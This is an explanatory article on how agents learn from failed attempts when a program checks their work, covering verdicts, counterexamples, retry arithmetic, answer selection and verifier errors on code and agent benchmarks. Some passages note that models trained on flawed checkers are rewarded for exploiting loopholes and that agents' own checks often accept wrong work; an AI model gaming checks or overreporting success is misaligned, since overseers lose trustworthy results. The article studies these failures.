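# What feedback lets agents learn from failure when rewards are verifiable

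## Attempts, verifiers and the two kinds of feedback

Some tasks have results that a program can check. A test suite runs code and compares its output with the right answers, a proof checker verifies each step of a formal proof, and the rules of chess determine who has won. Developers train and test many AI systems on such tasks because the check is easy to run and needs no human judge. After a failed attempt, the system may get back only the word "failed", or it may get some account of what went wrong. The account should presumably help more, but how much depends on whether the system then starts again from scratch, repairs the failed work, writes itself a note for later, or updates its underlying model.

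Suppose the task is to write a function that returns the median of a list of numbers, and the function returns this:

`sorted(xs)[len(xs)//2]`

The code sorts the list and picks the item at position `len(xs)//2`, which is half the length, rounded down (Python counts positions from 0). On [7, 1, 4] it gives 4, which is right. On [1, 2, 3, 4] it gives 3, but the right answer is 2.5, because the median of a list of even length is the mean of its two middle values.

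The system that wrote this is an *agent*: a language model or other learned system that makes attempts at a task and can receive feedback on them. The function is one *attempt*, a complete try at the task (papers on training call it a rollout). On longer jobs an attempt can take in many actions, such as opening files and running commands, before the agent submits anything. The *verifier* is the procedure that checks the attempt, in this case a suite of tests. Say the third test uses [1, 2, 3, 4]. The agent could then receive any of these messages:

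1. "Failed."
2. "Test 3 failed."
3. "Input [1, 2, 3, 4]: expected 2.5, got 3."
4. "A list of even length has no single middle item. Return the mean of the two middle values."

"Failed" is a *verdict*, which is only the verifier's pass or fail. Everything below it on the list is *diagnostic feedback*, which is any further information about where, how or why the attempt failed. The message that includes an input gives a *counterexample*, a specific input on which the attempt goes wrong. It also gives the correct result for that input.

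### A matter of degree

The boundary between verdict and diagnosis is easy to draw but not very informative, because the usefulness of a message depends on what else the agent can see. "Test 3 failed" is almost useless to an agent that cannot see the tests, but nearly as useful as the counterexample to one that can open the test file.

*Revisiting Feedback-Driven LLM Code Repair* (Lalonde, Keddache and colleagues, 2026) used 50 Java tasks whose checks were plain scripts that printed only pass or fail. The researchers converted these scripts into suites for JUnit, a standard Java test framework, which tested the same conditions but also reported where a check failed. Each converted check still tested a single true-or-false condition, so the report could identify the failing check but not the value the program had returned. When GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, tried to fix logical bugs in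 these programs, the JUnit report did not help it significantly more than the words "The code is wrong. Please fix it."

Feedback can also be too detailed. *Signal Reshaping for GRPO in Weak-Feedback Agentic Code Repair* (2026) compares five levels of hint on 400 code-repair problems. The model passed 44.5% of them without a hint, and the least detailed hint added 2.5 points. A summary of the repair strategy in about 180 words raised the rate to 53.5%, but the two most detailed levels gained less than that. These results depend on hints that another language model wrote with the correct fix in view. A test suite can print a counterexample automatically, but an explanation like the one about even-length lists has to come from a person, another model, or the agent's own guess about its failure, which may be wrong.

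The messages also can't be ranked on a single scale, because a test case and a hint in words can each be given without the other. *A Classroom Study of LLM-Generated Feedback Intervention in Introductory Programming* (2026) describes a course in which some students received only a failing test with its expected output, while others received only a hint in words. In *Safe by Accident* (2026), an experiment on code that has to survive a sudden crash, one form of feedback names a suspicious pattern in the code, such as a database commit inside a loop, and another supplies the crash scenario that broke the program. *LLF-Bench* (Cheng, Kolobov and colleagues, 2023), a set of tasks for agents that learn from feedback in words, borrows a classification from education research in which feedback can report present performance, explain past behaviour or suggest future behaviour. In the last message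 about the median, the first sentence explains past behaviour and the second suggests future behaviour.

There is a theoretical case for expecting large differences. Xu, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees*, consider an agent that must find a hidden solution of *L* steps, with |*S*| candidates for each step. They bound a quantity that tracks, roughly, how many attempts can still teach the agent something new before it knows the answer:

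| Feedback after each attempt | Bound (order of growth) | With 10 candidates and 5 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Whether all the steps are right | \|*S*\|^*L* | 100,000 |
| Which step is the first wrong one | \|*S*\| × *L* | 50 |
| The correction of the first wrong step | *L* | 5 |
| The whole solution | constant | 1 |

If the agent is told only whether it passed or failed, it may have to try every combination. If it is also told which step failed first, it can settle the first step in at most ten tries, then the next, and so on. The result depends mainly on the assumptions that the feedback is not misleading and that the agent can work out which solutions the feedback rules out. The figures also describe the worst case. A language model that already gets the median right on some of its tries does far better than a blind search through 100,000 candidates, so the practical gap between a verdict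 and an explanation could be far smaller than the table suggests.

### What a pass guarantees

A *reward* is a number that scores an attempt. A *verifiable reward* is one computed by a fixed program, for instance 1 if the tests pass and 0 if they do not. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to training, contrasts this with a learned reward model, a second neural network trained on human preferences to score answers. A learned reward model only approximates what people want, and the model being trained can exploit the errors in that approximation.

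Unit tests, proof checkers and game rules are all verifiers because each applies a set procedure to the attempt without relying on anyone's opinion. They differ considerably in how much a pass establishes.

Passing a test suite shows only that the program gave the expected results on the suite's inputs. If the suite for the median had contained only lists of odd length, the faulty program would have passed. It would also have passed on the even-length list [1, 2, 2, 3], because the two middle values are equal. A wrong attempt that the verifier passes is called a *false accept*. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, reports that measured pass rates on HumanEval, a well-known set of programming problems, fell by as much as 28.9% when researchers expanded its tests 80-fold. It also reports that for 28.5% of the tasks sampled from SWE-bench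 Verified, which takes its tasks from real software projects, an automated attacker found a patch that was known to be wrong but still passed.

Checkers of mathematical answers tend to make the opposite error, a *false reject*, in which they fail a correct attempt. For example, a checker that compares text will reject "0.5" if the reference answer is "1/2". Gupta and Joshi cite an audit in which four configurations of widely used checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same set of correct answers rewritten in different forms.

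A proof checker offers a much stronger guarantee. Lean is a language for formal mathematics in which a small core program, the kernel, checks every step of a proof. A proof that a function returns the median would cover every list, so no such proof could exist for the faulty program. But someone has to define "median" in the formal statement. If they defined it as the item halfway along the sorted list, Lean would accept a valid proof that the faulty program is correct. Lean's reference manual therefore distinguishes whether a theorem has a valid proof from what its statement means.

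*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, shows that checking a proof is separate from checking the statement it proves. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a 17-million-line Lean proof of the hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. Several independent checkers confirmed that the proof was valid. Separately, the communities relied on experts' vetting of the formal statement and used two tools to confirm that Alpöge's theorem was exactly that statement. Few formal problems are checked this carefully. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of five benchmarks that produced 4,833 findings, including statements so empty that proving them means nothing and statements that nobody could prove.

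In a game, the rules define winning, so the check is less likely to differ from the goal. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists win or loss among its verifiable outcomes, next to unit tests and proof checking. But a win shows only that one line of play beat one opponent, who may have been weak, or that it worked on one deal of the cards. According to the guide, a deterministic verifier removes the danger of gaming a flawed reward model, leaving only the case where a model passes without being right, though Gupta and Joshi's figures indicate that this is a large exception.

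### How a model produces an attempt, and what training on a reward means

A language model writes its answer one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each point the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, the software draws one at random according to those probabilities, and the token joins the text on which the next draw depends. If *x* is the task, *y* the answer and θ the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), the probability of the whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

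π_θ(*y* | *x*) = ∏_t π_θ(*y*_t | *x*, *y*_<t)

where *y*_<t stands for the tokens already written. Suppose that at the start of the median function the model gives a probability of 0.2 to a check for even length. About one attempt in five will then begin with the check, although the model has learned nothing in between. This is why a *fresh retry*, a new attempt from the original task alone, can succeed where the last one failed, and why researchers report pass@k, the probability that at least one of *k* independent attempts passes.

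Training on a reward means changing the model's weights θ to raise the average reward of its attempts. The training program samples attempts, scores them, and adjusts the weights so that the tokens of high-scoring attempts become more probable and those of low-scoring attempts less probable. When a verifier provides the scores, this is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a term that Gupta and Joshi trace to the Tülu 3 training recipe. A widely used version, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares several attempts at the same task.

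This procedure can't use the message about even-length lists, because a reward is a single number. Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026) object in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* that many verifiers already produce error messages that show what went wrong, and that training on the score discards them. They propose self-distillation, which trains a model to match the predictions it makes when given the feedback.

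### Where the lesson is kept

Suppose the agent has learned that even-length lists need separate treatment. It can keep that lesson in its current context, in stored notes or prompts, or in the model's weights.

The context is the text the model is given as it writes. If it includes the failed program and the test output, the next attempt is a *repair* and can use both directly. The model itself doesn't change, so the lesson is lost when the context is cleared. To keep the lesson after the task ends, the agent, or software around it, can save a note such as "for medians, check lists of even length" and put it back into the context when a similar task comes up. Training can instead store the lesson in the weights, making the model more likely to check for even length without a note.

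Papers differ on which parts of an agent can change with experience. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (Gao, Geng and colleagues, 2025) includes the model, its context, the agent's tools and its overall architecture. *ENGRAM* (2026) and *Learning What to Remember and What to Internalize in LLM Self-Evolution* (2026) use two stores, the weights and an external memory. Separating the current context from stored notes is useful here because most repair experiments save no notes. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues, 2026) points out that text in the context is available immediately but competes for limited room. Weights take up no room in the context, but they take a lot of compute to update, and an update that helps with one task can hurt others.

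### Solving one task and improving on new ones

Given enough attempts, an agent with a verifier can often write a correct median function by sampling programs until one passes. If it then discards the failures, it has learned nothing from the search and is just as likely as before to forget about even-length lists on the next task. Repair doesn't necessarily teach the agent anything either, since a counterexample can lead it to a working program without changing anything outside the context.

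Hübotter and colleagues also train a model on one hard programming question at a time. On questions that the model almost never solved at first, this training found solutions with a third of the attempts that repeated sampling needed. The training changes the model's weights, but the experiment measures success only on the question used for training, so it doesn't show whether the model got better at other questions.

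To find out whether a lesson carries over, researchers must test the agent on *held-out problems*, which played no part in the learning. An agent can improve on the tasks it learned from without improving on these. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them*, had agents write lessons from failed tasks in household simulations, customer service and web use, without showing them the verifier's judgments. With these lessons, the agents solved some of the tasks they had failed, but success on held-out tasks rose little and sometimes fell. Bad lessons were only part of the problem. When the researchers kept only lessons they had checked by hand, recovery on the old tasks improved in all five configurations, but in four of them held-out scores ended at or below those of an agent with no lessons. The checked lessons were correct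 but still tied to the steps of the task they came from.

*Learn2Play Bench* (2026) shows the same thing in games. It compares agents that play an identical game every time with agents that play a reshuffled version under the same rules. Some agents improved much more slowly with reshuffling, and a few kept choosing the same menu position after the menu had changed.

What an agent learns from one task can help it with later ones. Mirtaheri and colleagues gave a model a stream of tasks and scored each one before the agent could learn from it, so every score reflected what it had learned from earlier tasks. Across four environments, the success rate was 28.8% without any learning. It rose to 49.4% when the agent kept earlier attempts in its context, and to 51.6% when it also updated its weights with GRPO. All the tasks in a stream shared one environment, such as a single code repository or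 database, so much of the gain may come from familiarity with that environment. Ji, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Sentry*, also found that lessons from failures transfer to held-out tasks. Their system stores a lesson only after the agent has recovered from the failure, so each lesson records both what failed and what worked. *Don't Forget What You Just Learned* (2026) stores what the agent learns in weights instead. It trains small add-on modules on failed tasks, freezes them, and finds that they help on harder tasks the agent has never tried.

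## Retrying, selecting and stopping with a pass-or-fail verdict

An agent learns nothing by retrying until an attempt passes. Retrying is still the baseline that diagnostic feedback has to beat, because the compute used to produce and read an explanation could have gone to more attempts.

### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

Suppose a model writes a correct median function on 5% of its attempts, so that *p*, the probability that one attempt passes, is 0.05. Each attempt fails with probability 1 − *p*. If the attempts are independent, all *k* of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*, so

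pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

With 20 attempts this gives 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%.

The agent can stop at the first pass instead of always making all 20 attempts. It then makes attempt number *j* only if the first *j* − 1 have failed, which happens with probability 0.95^(*j* − 1). Adding these probabilities for *j* from 1 to 20 gives the mean number of attempts, (1 − 0.95^20)/0.05, or about 12.8. Stopping early therefore saves more than a third of the compute without lowering the success rate, as long as the verdict is right.

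Researchers don't know *p* in advance. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) gives the standard way to estimate pass@k: sample *n* attempts, count the *c* that pass, and calculate the share of all possible groups of *k* attempts that contain at least one pass. That share is 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*)/C(*n*, *k*), where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* things from *n*. If 2 attempts in 10 pass, the estimate of pass@5 is 78%. Substituting 0.2 for *p* in 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k* would give 67%, and this shortcut underestimates pass@k on average.

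A bigger trap is to use one average *p* for a whole set of tasks. Take a set in which half the tasks have *p* = 0.1 and the other half have *p* = 0. The average is still 0.05, but retries can only ever solve the first half:

| Attempts per task | Every task has *p* = 0.05 | Half have *p* = 0.1, half have *p* = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 5 | 23% | 20% |
| 20 | 64% | 44% |
| 50 | 92% | 49.7% |
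| 100 | 99% | 50% |

The same thing happens with real models. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, looks at Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from 2024, on 128 competition problems from the MATH benchmark. On average, the model solves a problem in 27% of attempts. If all the problems were equally hard, it would solve 96% of them within 10 attempts. It actually solves 61%, because it almost never solves 44 of the 128.

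The assumption that attempts are independent holds up much better. *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) analysed five separate sessions in which one model made 256 attempts at each of 500 problems. Each problem's success rate, *p*, hardly changed from session to session. But *p* varies between problems, and this makes progress slow. If *p* is 0.05 for every problem, every 14 or so further attempts halve the unsolved share. If *p* is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across problems, the unsolved share after *k* attempts is 1/(*k* + 1). It falls to 10% after 9 attempts, 5% after 19 and 2.5% after 39, so each halving requires roughly doubling the total number of attempts.

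Recent agents start from a higher level and show the same pattern. *CUA-SWE* (2026), a benchmark of visual software engineering tasks, gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra three attempts at each of 29 game tasks. The model solved 11 tasks (37.9%) on the first attempt, 17 (58.6%) within two and 18 (62.1%) within three. If all the tasks had been equally difficult, the first-attempt rate would have predicted 76% within three. Ten of the 18 solved tasks passed on every attempt, so retrying mattered only for the other eight.

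Pooling attempts from many different agents solves more tasks, though some can remain unsolved. Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *LLM-as-a-Verifier* that on Terminal-Bench V2, a set of command-line tasks, the attempts behind the public leaderboard include at least one success for 98.9% of tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, Iyengar counts 26 of 500 tasks that none of 175 submitted systems solved.

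### Choosing among finished attempts

Pass@k counts a task as solved if any attempt is right, but an agent usually has to submit only one. Its accuracy is pass@k multiplied by the probability that it picks a right attempt when there is one. *When does a scaling result justify a different allocation?* (2026), a review of evidence on how to allocate compute, argues for measuring the two factors separately. The second factor is 1 if the agent has an accurate verifier, since it submits an attempt that passed. Otherwise, it needs other information about which attempt is right. *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026) proves, for a constructed case, that even unlimited attempts can't substitute for that information.

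Majority voting submits the most common answer among the attempts. It works well when wrong answers vary. If 30% of attempts give the right answer and no single wrong answer reaches 10%, a large enough vote is right every time. But if 40% share the same wrong answer, a large vote is wrong every time, even though pass@k keeps climbing towards 100%. Voting therefore levels off at the share of problems whose most common answer is correct. For Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on the 500 problems of MATH-500, Bay and Yearick found that voting levelled off at 45% after about 64 attempts, while 88% of the problems had at least one right answer in 256 attempts. The gap was smaller for a stronger model on easier problems. Llama-3-70B-Instruct reached 97% by voting on school arithmetic, where every problem had at least one right answer among the attempts. Voting is also hard to apply to programs, because two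 correct programs rarely have the same text.

Another option is to have a language model score the attempts. The model assigns a probability to each possible score, and a conventional judge keeps only the most probable one. Suppose it gives one attempt a 60% chance of 17 and a 40% chance of 18, and another a 90% chance of 17 and a 10% chance of 18. A conventional judge scores both 17. Kwok and colleagues take the weighted average instead, which gives 17.4 and 17.1:

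*R* = Σ_*g* *p*(*g*) × *g*

where *p*(*g*) is the probability of score *g*. They repeat the scoring several times, ask separately about the specification, the output and signs of error, and average the results.

In one example, two attempts both produce a faster version of a slow database query, but only the successful one checks its output against the original query's on the real database. A conventional judge with a five-point scale gave them the same score in 88 of 100 runs and preferred the correct attempt in the other 12. Averaging over the same five points preferred the correct attempt in 69 runs and the failed one in 31. Breaking the judge's ties by coin flip would have favored the correct attempt in about 56 runs, so averaging recovers some information. But even with 20 levels and repeated scoring, the method ranks a failed attempt above a successful one in more than a fifth of comparisons.

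| Attempts to choose from | Average single attempt | Attempt with the best graded score | At least one right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench V2, five by GPT-5.5 | 83.1% | 86.5% | 92.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified, one each by three models | 76.1% | 78.2% | 84.4% |

Graded scores thus gain 3.4 of the 9 points available on Terminal-Bench and 2.1 of the 8.3 available on SWE-bench, where the best of the three models scored 76.8% on its own. An error-free pass-or-fail check would gain all the available points on both benchmarks.

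Asking more judges doesn't always help. In Iyengar's data, a third of the wrong answers on MATH-500 passed at least six of eight model judges, and calling nine judges instead of one changed success by at most 0.3 points. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the judges' errors overlapped less, and calling nine raised success by as much as 4.8 points.

Results also depend on whether the agent must submit something. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, distinguish ranking, which always returns the best of several attempts, from verification, which accepts or rejects each attempt and may return nothing. On SWE-bench Verified, Iyengar found that an agent with a single attempt solved 32.5% of tasks when it always submitted and 25.1% when a model had to approve the attempt first. The model had rejected some correct patches, and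 the agent had no second attempt. A strict threshold helped only when the agent had about four or more attempts.

*SWE-VERIFIER* (2026) points out that all these methods run every attempt in full before choosing one. Alternatively, the agent can propose several commands at each step and run only the one a verifier picks. In *Mid-Harness* (2026), the small agent TMAX-9B passed 64.6% of the tasks in TerminalBench-Lite when OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol chose among four candidates at each step, and 68.0% when it chose among eight. Some of that success may come from GPT-5.6 Sol's own knowledge of the tasks, because it is a much stronger model than TMAX-9B.

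### When to stop

Stopping at the first pass saves less than the 5% example suggests. Iyengar simulated it on programming-contest problems, using the models' measured success rates, and found that it saved 5 to 25% of attempts with about the same success. Giving the saved attempts to unsolved problems raised success by about half a percentage point. The agent never solved most of the problems and spent its whole allowance on them, so recognising hopeless tasks would save more than stopping at the first pass.

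A bare verdict does give some information about this, because every failure is evidence that *p* is low. Suppose the agent starts with no idea of *p* and treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely (a uniform prior). The probability of *n* failures in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the expected value of *p* after seeing them is

∫ *p*(1 − *p*)^*n* d*p* / ∫ (1 − *p*)^*n* d*p* = 1/(*n* + 2)

with both integrals running from 0 to 1. After 3 failures the next attempt has a 20% chance of passing, after 18 it has 5%, and after 98 it has 1%. If a pass is worth as much as 50 attempts cost, the agent should give up once the chance falls to 1 in 50, which takes 48 failures. Since more failures can only lower the estimate, an attempt that isn't worth making now won't become worth making later.

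The answer depends heavily on the prior. If the agent knows that half the tasks have *p* = 0.1 and the rest are impossible, it should give up after only 14 failures under the same rule. It is therefore better to learn the distribution of difficulty from similar tasks than to assume a uniform one. Iyengar's system does this with a small set of tasks whose results are known, then updates its estimate after every rejection and uses it to choose which task and which model to try next. Averaged over budgets, however, this did no better, within the margin of error, than stopping at the first pass and moving the unused budget to other tasks.

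An agent can also abandon an attempt early if a check shows that it can't succeed. A compiler could provide this check, but it needs a complete program. *Generative Compilation* (Mündler-Sasahara, Venev and colleagues, 2026) describes a workaround for Rust, a programming language with strict rules on types and memory. While the model is still writing, its software closes any open brackets, fills in missing code with placeholders and runs the ordinary compiler. The placeholders are valid wherever they appear, so any error should come from code the model has already written. For example, if line 3 passes text to a function that accepts only numbers, no later line can fix the error.

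The check must not reject a beginning that could still turn into a valid program, because that would cut off attempts that were going to pass. The researchers designed it to avoid this, and proved in Lean that it never rejects such a beginning in a small Rust-like language. To test how early it finds errors, they fed it 961 faulty files piece by piece. On average, it reported an error a third of the way through the file.

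In the best case, this greatly reduces the work that goes into failed attempts. With *p* = 0.05 and a limit of 20, the agent makes 12.8 attempts on average, of which about 12.2 fail. If it could abandon each failure a third of the way through, the total work would fall to the equivalent of 4.7 full attempts. But many failures don't show up this way. For example, no compiler would reject the faulty median function from the introduction.

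Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues tested seven models on two kinds of Rust task. Without feedback, 65.9% of the programs failed to compile. Compiling finished programs and returning the errors reduced this to 20.7%, and checking during generation reduced it to 13.1%. The early checks also cut the average extra time per task from 233 to 135 seconds. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of stopping early, because the models also had the compiler's error message when they restarted.

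### What retries do when the verdict can be wrong

So far a pass has meant success. Suppose instead that the verifier accepts every right attempt but also 2% of wrong ones. With *p* = 0.05, an attempt is right and accepted with probability 0.05, and wrong but accepted with probability 0.02 × 0.95 = 0.019. The share of accepted answers that are right is 0.05/0.069, or about 72%. On a harder task with *p* = 0.005, it is 0.005/0.0249, or about 20%. The share falls, even though the verifier's error rates are the same, because the harder task produces many more wrong attempts for each right one.

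More retries don't raise these shares. The agent makes its hundredth attempt in exactly the same way as its first, so an acceptance is no more trustworthy when it comes late. Iyengar gives the exact probability of ending with a right answer after up to *N* attempts:

*S*_*N* = (*a*/*s*) × (1 − (1 − *s*)^*N*)

Here *a* is the probability that one attempt is both right and accepted, and *s* is the probability that it is accepted, whether right or wrong. The first factor, *a*/*s*, stays fixed as the number of attempts grows. The second factor, the chance that at least one attempt passes, approaches 1, so their product cannot exceed *a*/*s*.

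| Outcome with 2% false accepts | *p* = 0.05, 20 attempts | *p* = 0.05, 200 attempts | *p* = 0.005, 20 attempts | *p* = 0.005, 200 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 55% | 72% | 8% | 20% |
| Wrong answer | 21% | 28% | 32% | 79% |
| No answer | 24% | 0% | 60% | 1% |

On the harder task, going from 20 attempts to 200 mostly replaces "no answer" with a wrong answer.

Retrying can lower the share of accepted answers that are right across a set of tasks. If half the tasks are of the easier kind and half of the harder kind, 59% of the answers accepted on the first attempt are right. With unlimited retries the share drops to 46%, because the easier tasks tend to finish first and later acceptances come increasingly from the harder ones.

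Stroebl and colleagues made the general argument in 2024 and measured its consequences on HumanEval. They used the original tests as the verifier and a much larger set to check which programs were correct. When they applied a penalty for each wrong program that passed, the best number of attempts was often below 10, even with free compute. For some weak models it was zero, because a passing program was too likely to be wrong. Retrying also can't make a weak model as accurate as a strong one if the strong model's first attempt is correct more often than the weak model's accepted attempts.

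Stronger models can have a higher or lower false-accept rate than weaker ones, depending on whether it is measured as a share of wrong programs or of passing programs. Stroebl and colleagues found that a larger share of the weaker models' passing programs were wrong. On the same benchmark, Iyengar found that the share of wrong programs that passed was higher for stronger models, rising from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. These findings are compatible because a stronger model's mistakes are subtler, so more of them pass, but it makes far fewer. For example, if a weak model is right 10% of the time and 1.5% of its wrong programs pass, about 12% of its passing programs are wrong. If a strong model is right 90% of the time and 31% of its wrong programs pass, about 3% of its passing programs are wrong.

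False rejects do less damage if they occur at random. If a verifier has no false accepts but rejects half of all correct attempts, it halves *p*, and the agent needs about twice as many tries. But retrying doesn't help if the verifier rejects every correct solution to a task. Stroebl and colleagues allowed for this case but weren't sure it arose in practice.

### How often verifiers err, and in which direction

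People write most official tests for agent benchmarks, and these tests can reject valid solutions or accept wrong ones. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) reports that 93 developers screened 1,699 SWE-bench tasks and flagged 61.1% of them for tests that could reject valid solutions. The 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified come from those that passed the screening. A year later, another audit found that the tests for 26 of these 500 still accepted wrong patches.

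Zhang and colleagues audited six other benchmarks by running attempts whose correctness they had established separately:

| Benchmark | Tasks audited | Confirmed defects |
|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench | 146 | 33 accept an attempt that falls just short; on 24 more, doing nothing passes the main check |
| DeepSWE | 106 | 36 give full marks to the reference solution with one block of changes removed |
| Agents' Last Exam | 82 | 27 accept a wrong attempt or reject a right one |
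| MCP-Atlas (a model is the judge) | 500 | 72 change their verdict on identical input; 47 reject a correct paraphrase |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 66 | 6 accept defective output |
| TB-Science 0.1 | 70 | 3 accept defective output |

False accepts are the most common error. One checker in Agents' Last Exam compares five totals from a set of transactions but does not check who made them, so it gives full marks to a program that assigns every transaction to an "unknown customer". The table counts tasks whose checks have loopholes, but an agent that makes honest attempts may seldom pass because of one. A model trained on such verdicts has more opportunity to find the loopholes and is rewarded when it does.

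Many real tasks have no official test, so developers may ask a model to write one. These verifiers tend to err in the opposite direction, by rejecting valid solutions. In *VerifierBench*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) had 19 models write verifiers for 222 agent tasks and ran them on 4,993 solutions, including unusual but valid ones and deliberate attempts to cheat. Depending on the model, the verifiers rejected 79 to 96% of the invalid solutions but accepted only 21 to 70% of the valid ones. GPT-6 Astra had the best overall score, rejecting 94.6% of the invalid solutions and accepting 67.4% of the valid ones.

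The false rejects were concentrated on certain tasks. In the records that Yin and colleagues could break down by task, 88 to 96% of them came from verifiers that rejected every solution they checked. Stroebl and colleagues had left this case open. On such a task, an agent could retry forever without passing. In one banking task, GPT-6 Astra's verifier had a list of permitted operations that omitted a harmless query the task allowed. All nine valid solutions used the query, so the verifier rejected them all.

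Models usually test a verifier before delivering it, but these tests often miss its faults. For half of the 16 faulty verifiers that Yin and colleagues examined closely, the model had tried only solutions that the verifier's mistaken rule happened to allow. For the other half, it had never seen a complete correct solution pass. Running one known correct solution would expose a verifier that rejects everything.

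Better instructions help to some extent. Zhang and colleagues' system, Veritas, tells the model exactly what evidence the verifier will have, supplies a library of rules that tasks tend to leave unstated, and asks it to judge results without prescribing how the agent should reach them. When all systems used the same underlying model, Veritas's verifiers matched the official verdicts more closely than the verifiers from seven other systems on all four benchmarks where running code decides the result. They were still too strict, accepting only 45% of the reference solutions on Terminal-Bench.

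Agents also check their own work before submitting it, and here false accepts are the main problem. Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, followed ten agents on command-line tasks. They ran the official test on the first complete solution an agent produced for each task and compared the result with the agent's own check. The agents ran some check 99.5% of the time. When a check reported an error, the solution was wrong in 92.7% of cases, and 90.3% of correct solutions passed. But the checks caught only 61.4% of wrong solutions, and because most first solutions were wrong, only 51.5% of the solutions that passed were correct.

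An agent that stops as soon as its own check passes will therefore often stop too soon. An error report from the same check is usually worth acting on, but the agents repaired only 49.4% of the errors they had correctly detected.

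## What an explanation of failure adds

When an attempt fails, the verdict rules out little beyond that attempt. An explanation can also rule out wrong answers the agent hasn't tried. A combination lock shows how much difference this can make.

### A four-digit lock

A four-digit lock has 10,000 possible codes. If the only feedback is whether the lock opens, each failed try eliminates one code, and a person who tries the codes in order needs about 5,000 tries on average and at most 10,000. Someone who guesses at random and forgets earlier guesses needs 10,000 on average. A language model that retries from scratch is like the second person, because it can write the same wrong program twice.

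Suppose the lock also shows the position of the first wrong digit. If 0000 fails at the first position, the code can't begin with 0, so a single failure eliminates 1,000 codes. Nine failures at a position are enough to determine its digit, because only one value is left. Finding all four digits takes at most 36 failures, so the lock opens by the 37th try.

If the lock shows which of the four digits are right, a person can test all four positions at once by trying 0000, 1111, 2222 and so on. If no digit in 0000 is right, 9^4 = 6,561 codes remain. After 8888, any digit still unknown must be a 9, so the search takes at most ten tries.

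The counterexample for the faulty median function works the same way. "Failed" rules out only the program that was tested, while "Input [1, 2, 3, 4]: expected 2.5, got 3" rules out every program that returns anything other than 2.5 for that list, including programs the agent hasn't written.

### How much information a verdict carries

Information theory measures a reply by how uncertain the recipient was about it beforehand. If an attempt passes with probability *p*, the verdict carries on average

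*H*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

bits, where one bit is the information in a fair coin toss. That is a full bit at *p* = 0.5, about 0.29 bits at *p* = 0.05 and 0.011 bits at *p* = 0.001. The value falls because an agent that nearly always fails could have predicted the verdict. Most of what remains comes from the rare passes: at *p* = 0.05 a pass carries 4.3 bits and a failure only 0.07.

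The essay *bits per sample* compares the verdict with being shown the right answer, which carries −log₂ *p* bits, where *p* is the agent's probability of producing that answer. This is 4.3 bits at *p* = 0.05 and 10 bits at *p* = 0.001, so the answer becomes more informative as a task gets harder, while the verdict becomes less informative. Longer attempts also reduce the information a verdict provides per unit of compute. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, calculates that when an attempt takes more than a million tokens, the verdict provides less than one bit per million tokens generated.

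The same measure applies to the lock. The last column gives the average information in the reply to the first try:

| What the lock shows after a failed try | Most tries needed | Average tries | Bits in the first reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10,000 | 5,000.5 | 0.0015 |
| Position of the first wrong digit | 37 | 19 | 0.52 |
| Which digits are right | 10 | 8.5 | 1.88 |
| Position and correct value of the first wrong digit | 5 | 4.6 | 3.69 |

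The number of bits in a message is only an upper limit on how much an agent can learn from it. A page of random letters contains many bits but eliminates no wrong answers, and most of a long error log may be unrelated to the fault. The lock example avoids this problem because everything the lock shows is about the code.

### Searching with counterexamples

Researchers in program synthesis, the automatic construction of programs from specifications, were using counterexamples in this way long before language models could write code. Their standard method is counterexample-guided inductive synthesis, which Jha and Seshia (2015), in *A Theory of Formal Synthesis via Inductive Learning*, describe as an exchange between a learner and a verifier:

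1. The learner proposes a program that agrees with every example collected so far.
2. The verifier looks for an input on which the program breaks the specification. If there is none, the search is over.
3. If the verifier finds one, it returns that input as a counterexample.
4. The learner discards every candidate that goes wrong on that input, then proposes another.

If the verifier is a test suite, the search can still end in a false accept.

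Suppose the learner has five candidates for the median function and tries them from top to bottom. In a list of odd length, the upper and lower middle items are the same item.

| Candidate | [1, 2, 3, 4], median 2.5 | [0, 0, 2, 3, 4], median 2 | [0, 0, 1, 5], median 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper middle item (the faulty program) | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Lower middle item | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Mean of all items | 2.5 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
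| Midpoint of smallest and largest | 2.5 | 2 | 2.5 |
| Mean of the two middle items (correct) | 2.5 | 2 | 0.5 |

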